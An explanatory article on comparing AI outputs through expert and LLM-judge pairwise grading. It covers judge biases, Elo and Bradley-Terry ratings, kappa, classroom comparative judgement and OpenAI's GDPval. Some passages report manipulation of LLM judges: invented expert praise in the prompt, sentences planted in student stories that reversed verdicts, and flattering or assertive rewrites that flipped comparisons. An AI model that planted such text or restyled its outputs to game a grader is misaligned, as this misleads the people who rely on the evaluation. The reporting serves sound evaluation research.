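# Pairwise expert grading of AI outputs and the use of several graders to reduce bias

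## How outputs are graded by comparison, and what bias in a grader means

In pairwise expert grading, a person who knows the field reads two AI outputs for the same task and picks the better one. Psychologists and teachers were using paired comparisons long before chatbots existed. Evaluators of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) adopted the method because much of the work people now give these models, such as writing a legal memo or making a slide deck, has no answer key for software to check against. Experts are expensive, so evaluators also use LLMs as graders, called LLM judges. Because these judges have biases, evaluators often combine several graders into a panel.

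### One task, three ways to grade it

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built from 70 management-consulting assignments. In one of them, a fast-fashion company ships 4,500 container units a year from Shenzhen to Rotterdam. The consultant must write a memo recommending either an annual contract at $2,200 a unit, $9.9 million in all, or the spot market at $1,100 a unit plus fuel. The task contains a trap, a policy file that gives a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton but requires the live market price. At $400, the spot market costs $8.19 million and appears cheaper. At $620, which is within the usual range for mid-2026, it costs $9.97 million and the contract is cheaper.

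Suppose two consultants both find the live price and recommend the contract. Memo A shows only the calculations behind that advice. Memo B adds that the options are only $72,000 apart and that a $9 drop in the price per ton of fuel would reverse the recommendation. Graded against an answer key, both memos would get the same mark. A client would probably prefer B, so the evaluator needs a way to express that preference as a number.

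The simplest option is an absolute score, also called a pointwise score. The grader reads memo A alone and gives it, say, 7 out of 10. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists educational feedback among the jobs that need this kind of scoring. An absolute score can show whether a memo is good enough to send, which a comparison cannot. But the grader decides what a 7 means from memory, so another grader, or the same one next month, may apply a different standard.

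A rubric lists criteria, and graders check the output against each one. Asthana and colleagues asked former consultants to rate every response from 0 to 3 on five criteria (data integrity, rigour, relevance, execution and format) and added about 15 pass-or-fail checks per task. For the freight memo, one of these is whether the final recommendation is right. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, uses only true-or-false criteria, about four per task, and an output must meet all of them to pass. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria for each task and ranked them by importance. An expert took 10 to 20 hours to write a task and its criteria and do the first grading.

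Those hours give the evaluator a record of why an output scored what it did. But a rubric only gives points for what its writer foresaw. Memo B's warning about the $72,000 gets no points unless the rubric lists it. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers grade legal work, raises this objection and also mentions the halo effect, in which a grader who likes a memo overall marks it up on every line. In the data of Asthana and colleagues, scores on the five consulting criteria had an average correlation of about 0.6, which may reflect the halo effect or may mean that good memos tend to be good in several ways.

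In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads A and B together and says which is better. Some evaluators also allow a tie. Yang and colleagues trace the case for this method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on one. The grader can reward B's warning even if no one listed it beforehand. However, the verdict does not include the grader's reason or show how good either memo is, so B could win even if neither is fit to send.

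### Who grades, for how much, and with what in view

The cheapest human graders are members of the public. On Chatbot Arena, a website that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote before the site reveals the models' names. The visitors are unpaid, and nobody checks what they know. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the cost of human evaluation in general at roughly $1,000 or more per 1,000 items. A dollar per item may pay for a quick opinion from a crowd worker, but not for a careful reading of a freight memo.

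The price of expert grading varies widely. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers at large firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125. The study's 3,069 gradings came to about $48,500, or roughly $16 each, although many of the lawyers worked pro bono. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Long documents raise the cost further. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), where professionals compare AI work with human work, a grader's first look at a task took 109 minutes on average, which costs about $86 at median wages.

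Grading with an LLM judge cost an average of 27 cents per report in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, and $629 for all 2,304 evaluations. The judge that Wang and colleagues chose can grade the public half of their benchmark, which takes several thousand yes-or-no verdicts, for 70 cents. At these prices, evaluators can collect sets of gradings that no one would pay people to do, such as the roughly 125,000 that Vidgen and colleagues collected.

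A model grader often sees less than a human grader would. In *APEX-Agents*, the judge gets the task, the output, a log of the changes the AI system made and a single criterion, but not the steps that led to the result. Software first extracts the contents of any file, so the judge reads the extracted contents rather than the page a client would open. Wang and colleagues withhold even the task and give their judge only one response and one criterion, because they reason that each criterion should stand by itself and that the prompt might confuse the model. A judge can check "states the total spot cost" this way, but to answer "which memo would you rather receive" it would have to know who is asking and why.

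### From verdicts to ratings

Say 100 graders compare the two memos and 70 prefer B. B's win rate is 70%, and for two competitors that is all anyone needs. With twenty AI models, many of which have never met on the same task, evaluators want one scale for everything. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. It gives each competitor a positive strength s and sets

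P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If B has strength 7 and A has strength 3, B wins seven times in ten. Strengths of 14 and 6 would give the same answer, since only the ratio matters. In practice, evaluators start with the record of wins and losses and search for the strengths that make that record most probable.

The fitted strengths also predict comparisons that nobody has run. Suppose A beats a third memo, C, 60% of the time. B's odds against A are 7 to 3 and A's odds against C are 3 to 2, so B's odds against C should be 7 to 2, a win rate of about 78%. The model's big assumption is that odds combine this way. If graders prefer C to B, as can happen when each memo is strong on a different point, no set of three strengths will fit all three comparisons.

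Leaderboards usually print the strengths as Elo ratings, a scale familiar from chess. The rating is 400 × log10(s) plus a constant, so a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For memos B and A:

gap = 400 × log10(0.70 / 0.30) = 400 × 0.368 ≈ 147 points

To go from ratings R back to a win rate:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The constant added to every rating is arbitrary. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) sets it at 1500 and notes that only differences matter, so a 1500 on one leaderboard can't be compared with a 1500 on another. Classic Elo ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order in which results arrive. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers about scientific literature, avoids this by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons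 at once.

A win rate is hard to use unless the reader knows how ties were counted. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose the 100 graders gave B 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses. Under Chatbot Arena's rule, B's win rate is 70% and its lead is 147 points. For the same verdicts, dropping the ties gives a win rate of 75% and a lead of 191 points, while counting them as wins for B gives 80% and 241 points.

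### Random error and bias

Some of a grader's mistakes are random. Mistakes caused by tiredness or misreading a figure help B about as often as they hurt it, so they cancel out as gradings accumulate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the standard error of a rating is about 400/√N Elo points after N comparisons. That is 40 points after 100 comparisons, which is large relative to a 147-point lead, and 4 points after 10,000.

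Bias is error that leans one way. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the grader picks whichever memo comes first 60% of the time, and the evaluator always puts B first. B's win rate will settle at 60%, a lead of about 70 Elo points that does not exist. Roughly:

average of N gradings = true value + bias + random error (shrinking as 1/√N)

Extra comparisons reduce only the random error, so even after 10,000 of them the evaluator's estimate is precise but wrong. Showing each memo first in half of the comparisons fixes this, because any preference for the memo shown first then helps both memos equally.

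Human graders can be biased too. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters there can pick a winner, call a tie, or declare both answers bad, and the last option amounts to an absolute verdict. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters grew harsher over time, probably because better models had raised their expectations. This shift did not average out, even over more than a million votes. Chen and colleagues removed most of it by using other unchanged models as a reference. They estimated each month's harshness from those models and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

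Over the same period in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, plausibly because a harsh voter is harsh to both answers and the harshness cancels out in the comparison. A bias that favours one answer does not cancel out, and the biases that most worry researchers in LLM judges are of this kind. A judge with position bias prefers an output because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge with verbosity bias prefers a longer output when the extra length adds nothing. A judge with self-preference, which Wang and colleagues call self-enhancement bias, favours outputs from itself or its model family more than their quality justifies. Swapping the order of the outputs offsets position bias on average, but it does not offset the other two biases because each output's length and author stay the same.

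The qualifiers in those definitions are hard to apply. Memo B is longer than memo A and also better, partly because of the extra sentence. To call a preference for B biased, an evaluator needs another measure of quality, usually human verdicts. Wang and colleagues subtract the human pass rate from the judge's pass rate for each model under test, then compute the gap between the most and least favoured models. A judge whose pass rate is 5 points too high for every model scores zero on this index, as it should, because the error does not change the ranking.

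Adding different graders can reduce bias in a way that collecting more gradings from one grader can't, because biases in different directions partly cancel. This is the hope behind the 2024 proposal to replace one judge with a panel. Any bias that all the graders share will remain in the panel's judgments.

### Agreement, and agreement by luck

Evaluators seldom know the true value, so they check whether graders agree with each other. Inter-rater agreement is how often two graders reach the same verdict on the same item. Measuring it requires independent grades of the same item from at least two people, which some benchmarks don't collect. Asthana and colleagues had one expert grade each response and a second check that the grades were defensible. This review catches mistakes but doesn't measure how often two experts would agree if they graded independently. For *DRBench Pro*, two annotators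 labelled each item without seeing each other's labels or the LLM judges' verdicts, and a third settled the disagreements.

Raw agreement makes graders look more reliable than they are, because they can agree without judging the work. Two people who flip coins over which memo is better will agree half the time, so 50% agreement on pairwise verdicts is no evidence of reliability. The baseline can be higher when one verdict is more common than the other. When Vidgen and colleagues tested their LLM judge, the experts had marked 71.6% of the criteria in the sample as failed, so a judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with them on 71.6% of the criteria.

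Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It measures how much of the available room above chance the graders actually covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who agree on 80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. The judge that always answers "not met" has a kappa of 0. The real judge in *APEX-Agents* matched the experts on 736 of 747 labels, or 98.5%. Chance would have given about 59%, so its kappa is roughly 0.96.

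Basic kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. It therefore suits yes-or-no criteria better than verdicts of win, tie or loss, because a tie is closer to a win than a loss is. Patwardhan and colleagues preferred a measure that gives partial credit for near agreement.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for a bias that the graders share. Yang and colleagues warn that graders who agree closely may have converged on surface cues that are only loosely connected to quality. Two graders that always pick the longer memo will agree every time. They would both choose memo B even if its extra sentence were padding.

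## Scores against comparisons: tests that grade the same work both ways

People who prefer comparisons to scores usually cite Thurstone's observation about telling things apart and argue that a comparison removes the effect of strict and lenient markers. Exam researchers have been testing both ideas on pupils' work since the 1990s, well before anyone applied them to AI outputs.

### From Thurstone to the classroom

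Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment turns choices into measurements. He assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions scatter around a typical value q. The chance of choosing A over B then depends on the gap between their typical values, relative to the scatter:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If A and B are equally good, the chance of preferring A is 50%. If A is better by one σ, it is about 84%. The Bradley-Terry model also converts a difference in quality into a probability, using a curve of nearly the same shape.

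Thurstone studied things like the loudness of tones and the strength of attitudes. Alastair Pollitt, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, began applying Thurstone's method to exam work in the 1990s, as Kimbell (2021) recounts in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*. Pollitt's main argument was that comparing pieces of work cancels out a judge's personal standard. Suppose essay A deserves 30 marks out of 40 and essay B deserves 32. If a lenient marker gives A 32 and a strict marker gives B 29, the weaker essay comes out ahead. If either marker reads both essays and picks the better one, B wins, because the marker is equally strict with both. Voters' harshness cancelled out in the same way on Chatbot Arena. A marker's strictness would also cancel out if the same marker scored both essays.

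Kimbell's group at Goldsmiths, University of London, tried the method on design and technology portfolios. In the first trial, six researchers compared 20 paper portfolios and often had to wait for one that a colleague was reading. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with an earlier one. The group then put 357 portfolios from 17 schools online, where 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, under 6% of the possible pairs.

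To work with so few comparisons, the software chose each new pair based on the results so far, a technique called adaptive pairing. For the first four rounds it matched portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that it looked for pairs in which the favourite's odds of winning were about 2 to 1. The information in a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.22 at odds of 2 to 1, and less than 0.05 when the favourite wins 95% of the time, so asking a judge to compare an excellent portfolio with a terrible one adds little information.

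Schools now use comparisons on a large scale. In one project, more than 1,600 teachers judged the writing of 8,512 pupils by comparing two pieces at a time, without any marking criteria (*Comparative judgement provider says study shows system works in high-stakes context*, in the British education magazine Tes).

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Supporters of the method often point to its reliability figures. The usual one is scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in the final scores is real:

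reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

A reliability of 1 would mean no measurement error. *Comparative Judgement*, an explainer from the English exam board AQA, mentions a review that found values from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners usually reach with a mark scheme. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*.

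Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment objected in 2015 that adaptive pairing itself pushes this number up. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, describe simulations in which random data produced reliabilities above 0.8. To see how this could happen, suppose every essay is equally good and a coin decides every comparison. After four rounds, one essay in sixteen has won four times by luck. From then on it will win about half its comparisons, like every other essay. Against randomly chosen opponents, that record would pull its rating back towards the middle. But the software now matches it with other highly rated essays, and winning half of those comparisons is consistent with a high rating. Its rating therefore stays high, and the formula treats the resulting spread in ratings as real differences in quality.

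Kimbell reports that the company running the software added a fix to the algorithm. Still, a reliability figure from an adaptive study means little unless the researchers have checked for this effect. For example, one set of 150 English essays, written for GCSEs (the exams that pupils in England take at about 16), was judged in both an adaptive study and a study with randomly chosen pairs. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for the other, yet its scores were slightly worse at predicting the pupils' other English results.

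### The same essays, marked and compared

Those 150 essays come from the most useful test of comparison itself, Benton and Gallacher's 2018 paper *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* 17 examiners had also marked every essay in the ordinary way, so Benton and Gallacher tested which scores best predicted the same pupils' results in English coursework and English literature.

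Benton and Gallacher also built a set of fake comparisons. For each pair of essays that a judge had compared in the random-pairs study, they took the marks one examiner had given the two essays and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner. If the marks were equal, they picked a winner at random. They then fed the fake results into the same kind of statistical model as the real ones.

| Method | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
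|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the examiner's use of the scale | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Fake comparisons made from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Real comparisons did better than a single mark, but the fake ones did about as well as the real ones, even though no examiner had compared anything. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the advantage comes from having about 13 judgements per essay and a model that corrects for examiners' severity, and that putting two essays side by side adds nothing. With only about 125 pupils, gaps of a few hundredths could be chance. The result still weakens the claim that people are better at comparing essays than at marking them.

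Comparisons could still be more efficient than marking if judges made them quickly enough. *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, a post from No More Marking, a British company that sells the method to schools, cites research by the exams regulator Ofqual as showing that comparisons match the accuracy of double marking in half the time. Benton and Gallacher instead found that comparisons took about as long as triple marking and predicted about as well as double marking. Their judges took 3.5 minutes per pair, whereas a No More Marking blog had claimed 23 seconds for GCSE essays. For essays as long as those in the study, that would mean reading almost 3,000 words a minute. Benton and Gallacher call that speed "not credible", though they allow that the company's essays may have been shorter.

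In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested a quicker way to score essays. Examiners placed each essay in a broad level for content and another for technical accuracy, without deciding on an exact mark within the level. Grading 1,000 essays three times each this way would take 157 hours, and the scores correlated at 0.71 with the pupils' marks on a similar essay. Comparisons would take 304 hours to reach the same correlation. Ordinary marking by one examiner would take 149 hours and reached 0.60 to 0.64. Each method was tested on a different set of 150 essays, and the new methods did not differ statistically significantly in how well they predicted the pupils' other marks, so the time saving is the firmer result. An evaluator with a few hours of expert time might do as well with quick, coarse scores from three people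 as with a long series of comparisons.

### A year of AI judges in schools

No More Marking has since added LLM judges to its service, though its first results with them were bad. Its *Superintelligent judges*, from January 2025, describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared stories by ten-year-olds. Swapping the order of the stories changed 23% of the model's verdicts. When the testers added praise for the weaker story from two invented experts to the prompt, the model changed 75% of its verdicts. Planting a few sentences at the end of the stories themselves reversed one comparison every time. The company decided that LLMs could not judge without people.

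A few months later the company was much more positive. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* reports that it ran a trial with 5,251 pupils and had the AI make every comparison twice to counter position bias. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 teacher decisions. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a later round with about 70,000 pieces of writing, in which the AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 decisions. Two teachers typically agree about 85% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, rates of 83% and 85% correspond to kappas of about 0.66 and 0.70. Agreement was lower for history essays, at 77%, according to Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool*.

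Most of the disagreements were over pieces of similar quality. On a scale from about 300 to 700, half involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points. The company reviewed the largest disagreements and attributed them to teachers clicking the wrong button or marking down a good piece because of its handwriting. That may be right, but the company was reviewing a product it sells. It recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and teachers 10%, so that teachers still see each piece twice.

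In April 2026, after a year of this, Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's education director and chief executive, reviewed the work in *The black box of AI assessment*. They distinguish reliability, which is whether repeating the assessment would give the same result, from validity, which is whether the result means what it should. The AI judges agree with each other more than teachers do, but Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that a judge that only measured essay length would also be very reliable.

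Their evidence for validity is the agreement with teachers, the correlation between a pupil's scores in different sessions, and a growth curve in which younger children improve fastest. In the 2025 trial, scores from the AI session had a correlation of 0.65 with the same pupils' scores from the previous September, against 0.58 between two earlier human-judged sessions. The correlation and the growth curve are weaker evidence than the agreement with teachers, because a judge that rewarded length might produce both. Children who write a lot in September probably write a lot in spring, and older children write more. The agreement with teachers has the same weakness if teachers reward length as well. Christodoulou and Wheadon still plan to check the scores against separate tests of reading and mathematics.

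They also say they can't find a way to game the AI judges. Planted sentences had fooled the company's test model 15 months earlier. They report no results from repeating that test, and they list resistance to gaming as work still to do.

No More Marking argues that LLMs, like people, are better at comparing than at marking. It says that the marks LLMs gave were often baffling, but its posts give no figures for them. Newer models can give sensible scores on simple tasks, though. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate how toxic or how positive sentences were, and on average the judges were only 0.11 points from human raters on a 7-point scale. But changing the rating scale alone could shift a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points. On a separate task, marking answers right or wrong, models with similar accuracy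 differed widely in leniency. An evaluator who scores one output with one model and a rival output with another therefore has the same problem as an exam board whose markers differ in strictness.

### AI outputs in both formats

Unlike school essays, chatbot answers come from systems that developers can tune to please the grader. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a change of style alone would sway an LLM judge in each format. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, and told it not to change any facts or fix any mistakes. The judges then graded the pair again.

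The rewritten loser became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. All three styles worked about equally well. The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The two with 70 billion or more parameters were no more resistant overall than the two with 3 billion.

A second experiment used answers that software could check for quality. Each prompt had three formatting rules, such as a set number of paragraphs, and the judges had to grade only how well an answer followed them. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave the two answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues then gave a more assertive tone to answers that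 broke one or two rules. This made the judges much worse at picking the better answer in a direct comparison, but hardly changed the accuracy of their scores.

When Tripathi and colleagues gave the three lowest-ranked chatbots a more assertive tone, the chatbots' Elo ratings rose sharply under pairwise grading and moved less when the ratings came from absolute scores. The change under pairwise grading would be enough to distort a leaderboard.

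Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that whether scores are safer than comparisons depends on the outputs. They tested LLM judges against human verdicts on 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, a dataset in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge matched the human verdict.

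| Judge | Trick pairs, scores | Trick pairs, comparisons | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 36 | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 68 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 55 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 52 | 69 |

On the trick pairs, every judge did better with scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when comparing, so the polish was pulling it towards the wrong answer. On ordinary pairs, every judge did better with comparisons, GPT-4o by 17 points. Part of that gap probably comes from ties. A judge that gives both answers an 8 can't show a slight preference, so its result won't match that of a human who preferred one.

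The same arithmetic may explain some of what Tripathi and colleagues found. Suppose two memos both deserve a 6, and a confident tone adds 0.2 to a judge's impression of one of them. On a 7-point scale, both still get a 6. In a comparison, the 0.2 is the only difference between them, so it decides the verdict. Comparisons are more sensitive than scores to small differences, so they are better at detecting slight differences in quality but also more easily biased by style.

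Jeong and colleagues also think that seeing two candidates side by side draws too much attention to the most obvious difference between them. Their example is an interviewer who chooses the more fluent of two engineers, though the other has stronger technical skills. As evidence, they report that in 64 of 100 wrong verdicts where the judge had first listed each answer's strengths and weaknesses, the list correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge went on to choose.

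To fix this, Jeong and colleagues had the judge assess each answer separately in writing, then compare the two answers using both assessments. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the trick pairs rose from 68% to 78%, the same as with scores. It reached only 69% when it wrote similar assessments with both answers in view, so the gain seems to come from reading the answers separately. On ordinary pairs, though, separate assessments lowered its accuracy from 67% to 64%. The method barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy on either set. GPT-4o also had the smallest gap between formats on the trick pairs, and every judge in both studies dates from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

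Whether experts make the same mistake is less clear. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which both human and AI graders gave ratings of AI outputs that were inconsistent with their rankings. But that inconsistency doesn't show which format is more accurate. In the GCSE study, Benton and Gallacher checked whether examiners who compared essays favoured long ones more than examiners who marked them, and found no sign that they did. The examiners who compared essays had marked the same exam before and knew what to look for.

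### Good enough, and in what order

A comparison alone can't show whether an essay is good enough, so exam boards need a fixed standard to rank it against. AQA's *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* describes a practical way to provide one by mixing in essays known to sit at the grade boundaries. An essay that ranks above the boundary essay for a grade earns at least that grade. An evaluator of AI memos could do the same with a memo that a client has already accepted, but someone has to make an absolute judgement about that memo first.

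Comparisons can also fail to give a ranking. If three memos differ in three ways, and a grader always prefers the memo that is better on two of the three, the grader could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| | Correct figures | Clear advice | Useful warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo A | best | worst | second |
| Memo B | second | best | worst |
| Memo C | worst | second | best |

Memo A beats memo B on figures and warnings, B beats C on figures and advice, and C beats A on advice and warnings, so the preferences run in a circle. The grader has followed one sensible rule and would give the same three verdicts again, so collecting more of them won't help. A Bradley-Terry model would give all three memos equal strength and wrongly predict a 50% win rate for every pair.

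Absolute scores can't form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because numbers always have an order. Scoring therefore produces a consistent ranking even if the grader hasn't resolved the conflict.

Tripathi and colleagues used a public dataset of AI answers to count how often a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. This happened in 10.8% of samples with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the judge and in 7.6% with the 70-billion version, even though the researchers varied the order of the answers to limit position bias. When judges ranked three answers at once, replacing one of the three led them to reverse their order of the remaining two in 7% to 17% of cases.

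## GDPval: professionals compare AI work with human work

GDPval is a benchmark that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in September 2025. It uses expert comparison to evaluate the kinds of work done by nurses, lawyers, film editors and concierges. In each comparison, one piece of work comes from an AI model and the other from a professional in the field.

### From GDP to 220 public tasks

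GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label each task in a US government database of occupations as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

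The team then recruited people from those occupations through LinkedIn and direct outreach. Applicants needed at least four years of experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Only about one in ten was accepted, and those accepted had 14 years of experience on average. Graders also filled in a questionnaire about their occupation. None of the paper's authors did any grading, and graders' pay, which started at $40 an hour, did not depend on how the models performed.

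Each expert turned a piece of their own work into a task with a request, any reference files, and the finished product, which OpenAI calls a deliverable. In one example from the team's conference poster, a concierge works at a private golf club in Hawaii that lets new members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge must produce a PDF that explains to colleagues, step by step, how to book those stays. The reference files are a list of the steps and a set of screenshots, and the PDF has to look professionally branded on screen and in print.

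Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average, and the writer revised it between reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the results in the paper come from this open subset. The writers estimated that these tasks take a professional 404 minutes on average, which is worth $361 at median wages.

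### What a grader does

A grader opens the request and the reference files, then the unlabelled deliverables. For the golf club task, a concierge would check that no booking step is missing, that each screenshot is beside the right step, and that the document is fit to give to colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the grader ranks the deliverables and marks the AI's as "better", "as good as" or "worse than" the human's. The grader also gives written reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, records each verdict as a win, tie or loss for the model.

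The average comparison took more than an hour. Because a model rarely produces the same output twice, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each of the seven models three times on every task and had three people grade each result. Each model therefore needed nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks. At one hour per comparison and $40 an hour, grading each model costs at least $79,000.

Besides reducing random error, using several runs and several graders per task lets an evaluator distinguish variation among graders from variation in a model's work, which a single run and a single grader would not allow. For example, when three graders disagree about the same PDF, the variation comes from the graders. It probably comes from the model if all three like its first PDF and dislike its second.

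### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best model in the 2025 paper was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Graders rated its work as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models had improved quickly. In the paper's cost analysis, the win rate was 12.5% for GPT-4o (spring 2024) and 39.0% for GPT-5 (summer 2025).

Newer models have since overtaken all of these. On their poster for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues report that several models have passed 50% and that the best wins or ties about 74% of the time against industry experts. This is the most recent result published with a description of expert grading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is unclear whether professionals graded those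 comparisons, so the scores may not be comparable with the 74%. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) instead gives Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs with AI judges.

All the percentages labelled "wins or ties" count a tie as a success for the model. The poster calls 50% the parity line, but on this measure parity is higher. Suppose a model and a professional are equally good and graders call a tie in 20% of comparisons. Each side then wins 40%, and the model's "wins or ties" figure is 60%. In general:

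parity on "wins or ties" = 50% + half the share of ties

Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, so it was below parity whatever the share of ties. A model that wins or ties 74% is above parity unless almost half of all comparisons are ties. Epoch AI shows only wins by default, which avoids counting ties in the model's favor, but a model as good as the professionals would then score below 50% if any comparisons were tied.

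### What the written reasons revealed

Patwardhan and colleagues read through the graders' written reasons and found three main kinds of complaint: the model had not followed the instructions, had got facts wrong, or had produced badly formatted files. They then had an AI model sort all the reasons into these groups and into narrower ones, such as missing deliverables. Adding up the narrower labels gives these shares of all samples:

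| Complaint | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Formatting errors or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Outputs from Gemini and Grok often lacked a promised file or included it in the wrong format. For every model, graders cited factual errors least often. This may be partly because such errors are harder to notice. A concierge sees at once that a screenshot is missing, but has to check the steps against the reference file to find a wrong one. Similarly, in the consulting benchmark's freight task, a memo with the placeholder fuel price would look as tidy as one with the live price.

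The paper's summary of the two best models changed between versions. According to the original version, Claude excelled on aesthetics, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. In the final version, GPT-5's strength is following instructions. The error counts only weakly support either description of GPT-5. Its rate of factual errors was half a percentage point lower than Claude's, and it failed to follow instructions slightly more often. The two models differed more in formatting, where Claude made fewer errors. Claude also did better than GPT-5 on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, but worse on plain text.

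Together, the complaints cover only about 15% of Claude's samples, although Claude lost 52% of its comparisons. Some reasons were too unclear to label. In many other cases, the model's version probably had no error that a grader could name, and the professional's was simply better.

An experiment with GPT-5 suggests that presentation matters to graders. More than half of the PDFs the model made contained stray black squares. The team prompted the model to convert its pages to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of this gain may have come from changes other than appearance, because the prompt also asked for other checks, and the team had the model produce four versions and used a GPT-5 judge to pick the best.

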